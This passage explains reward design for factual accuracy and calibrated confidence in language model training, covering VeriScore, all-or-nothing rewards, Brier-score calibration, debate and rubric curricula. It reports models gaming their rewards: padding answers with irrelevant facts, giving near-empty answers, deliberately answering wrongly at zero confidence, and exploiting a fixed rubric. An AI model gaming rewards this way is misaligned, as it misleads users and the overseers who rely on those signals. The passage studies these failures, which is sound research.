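Software can do some of the checks that raters have no time for. VeriScore uses a language model to extract every checkable claim from an answer, searches the web for each one, and has a model decide whether the results support it. The answer's precision is the fraction of these claims that the results support. The original program took about two minutes per answer. Chen and Kulikov's group at Meta reduced this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, which made it fast enough for training.

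Rewarding precision alone teaches a model to say less, because a single safe claim earns full marks. The Meta group's reward counteracts this:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's, otherwise 0)

The extra 1 in the first fraction's denominator penalises very short answers. The second term rewards each additional supported claim, but by less each time, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. In this invented example, λ is 0.1 and the last column leaves out the third term.

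| Supported claims | F / T | F / (T + 1) | With the payment for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | **1.00** | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | **0.82** | 1.05 |
| 32 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | **1.13** |

Each version of the reward favours a different answer, and the last favours the one with eight unsupported claims.

Rewarding detail created another problem. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B changed under different rewards, averaged over six tests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's.

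| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and a little detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Without the relevance term, the model raised both its precision and its number of supported claims by adding general statements that had little to do with the question. The relevance term largely corrected this, except when the reward for detail was large. The researchers used versions of VeriScore for both training and testing, and no humans checked the answers.

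*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) protects detail in another way, by rewarding the model for including facts from a checklist prepared in advance. The checklist contains only facts already in the starting model's knowledge, so that training doesn't encourage guessing.

### All or nothing

Claim-level precision, like FORK's precision term, gives every statement equal weight, so a wrong dose lowers the score no more than a wrong date. Under the all-or-nothing reward from Chen, Asai and colleagues, a single contradiction in any claim reduces the score to zero.

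Adding detail never raises this reward. If a model adds a claim that is 70 per cent likely to be right to an otherwise perfect answer, its expected reward falls from 1 to 0.7. Only the penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps detail in the answers. When the penalty was weak, the model got its reward by giving very short, uninformative answers, but tripling the penalty prevented this.

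With a suitable penalty, the model became more selective. Its biographies fell from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). On short questions about obscure facts, where it could answer "I don't know", it declined 55 per cent of the time and its wrong answers fell from 71 to 27 per cent. When the researchers made it guess, it was as accurate as before, so it hadn't lost knowledge. The same model trained on VeriScore precision made more errors, and its score on a test of general answer quality fell from 54.7 to 42.2. Under the all-or-nothing reward, that score was 53.9.

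The judge looks only for contradictions, however. An invented journal article could pass if no retrieved page contradicts it.

### Whether the gains hold up

Amatya and colleagues retested five methods for improving factual accuracy, including the Meta group's, and couldn't fully reproduce any of the published results. When they trained the same Llama model with each method and ran the same tests on each version, none was clearly more accurate than the original model, apart from one very small gain on biographies. The version with the highest precision on biographies had learned to give answers of about one word, averaging 0.6 claims each, which explains its score.

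These results are a reason for caution about the published figures, but they don't refute the methods. The researchers trained each method once, often for much less time than the original papers did. The Meta method got a tenth of its original training and, in its original setting, improved precision by one to three points instead of 23.

They also criticise the Meta reward for giving credit to true but irrelevant claims, which they found in 36 per cent of the model's biographies. But such claims were at least as common with the other methods that gave long answers, so the reward may have failed to remove an existing tendency rather than created a new one.

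The claim checker, VeriScore, makes mistakes, mostly by being too strict. Where the two human annotators agreed, it was correct on 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. A model trained on its verdicts would therefore lose some reward for true claims that are hard to find on the web.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also help readers by stating how likely its answer is to be right. Training on correctness alone discourages this, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and used the reward

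correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities.

Suppose an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right. A model that states 70 per cent receives 0.91 if it is right and −0.49 if it is wrong, an average of 0.49. Claiming certainty averages 0.40, and claiming 50 per cent averages 0.45. Stating the true chance gives the highest average reward, which makes this a proper scoring rule. An honest model's average reward is the square of its chance of being right, so finding an answer that is more likely to be right also raises its reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula from a model of users who act on an answer only above some confidence threshold, averaging the reward over all thresholds.

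On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the model was about as accurate after this training as after ordinary training (62.1 against 63.0 per cent), but the typical gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy fell from 37 points to 3. On six other tests the gap was 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training, so the model was still far from reliable outside the subject it had trained on. It also sometimes expressed high confidence in contradictory answers.

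A small change to the formula can encourage deliberate mistakes. If the squared penalty counts double, an honest model with a 40 per cent chance of being right earns −0.08 on average. It would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state a confidence of 0, which earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a small Qwen model with several such rewards. The table shows its accuracy on questions from which they had sometimes removed the relevant sources.

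| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With the Brier penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With a logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

In theory, a model does better by deliberately answering wrongly when its chance of being right is below 50 per cent under the doubled penalty, or below about 65 per cent under the logarithmic one. As the theory predicts, accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions. Some of the model's answers were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

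These methods grade the confidence a model states as a number, not its tone, so a model could write a page of assured prose and then put its confidence at 40 per cent. Damani and colleagues describe an earlier method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues that comes closer to grading tone, because its reward depends on how confident the answer seems to a listener.

Calibration training also needs questions with known answers. If it used raters' approval instead of correctness, the model would learn to predict approval. It might report 70 per cent confidence in the 780 mEq answer from the earlier example because 70 of 100 raters preferred it, even though the dose is wrong.

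### Critiques and debate

When nobody knows the answer in advance, another model may be able to help the rater. It can critique an answer by pointing out possible errors, or two models can debate by defending opposite answers, and the rater chooses between them. Both methods depend on errors being easier to confirm than to find. For the bicarbonate question, a critic might object that 780 mEq is the full deficit and that correcting all of it in four hours is dangerous. A rater with a medical reference could confirm this quickly, but one without a reference would have to choose between two plausible arguments.

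Critics also object to correct answers. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong, and a critic objects to 80 per cent of the wrong answers and 30 per cent of the right ones. A rater who rejects every criticised answer keeps 42 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so accuracy among the accepted answers rises from 60 to 84 per cent, but the rater also rejects 18 right answers. If only five of the 100 answers were wrong and the critic objected at the same rates, nearly nine in ten of the rejected answers would be right.

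Kenton and colleagues report that their mathematics judge became worse at recognising errors as training went on, and that training by debate reduced this kind of reward hacking. Their judge was a model, and people may be easier to mislead, given how persuasive they found AI assistants that argued for false answers. Developers also have to train the critics, and a critic rewarded for convincing raters could learn to make persuasive objections to correct answers.

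Simpler help may also work. Zhou's judge became much harder to fool when it wrote down its own answer first. A human rater could do the same, but only on questions the rater can answer.

### Questions without a checkable answer

Stories have no correct answer, so a rater's preference is much closer to what the developer wants. Preference training can still go wrong. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rubric to train a small Qwen model to write fiction. The model's reward rose almost to the maximum, but the quality of its stories, as judged by GPT-5.2, soon stopped improving.

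Their alternative compares the model's stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, with the untrained model as judge. Every 100 training steps it adds a new criterion, which receives half the total weight, so the model has less time to exploit any one of them. GPT-5.2 preferred the resulting stories to the untrained model's 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for the fixed rubric. Human readers preferred them 70.5 per cent of the time.

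Many questions involve both fact and preference. Someone deciding whether to have an operation needs accurate survival figures, but no source can settle how much pain an extra year of life is worth to them. A developer could check the figures claim by claim and let raters judge the tone and order of the advice.

Some factual questions also have no answer in the available sources. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should then reply "not enough information" with full confidence or offer its best guess with near-zero confidence. A scoring rule can reward either reply, depending on which one the developer counts as correct.
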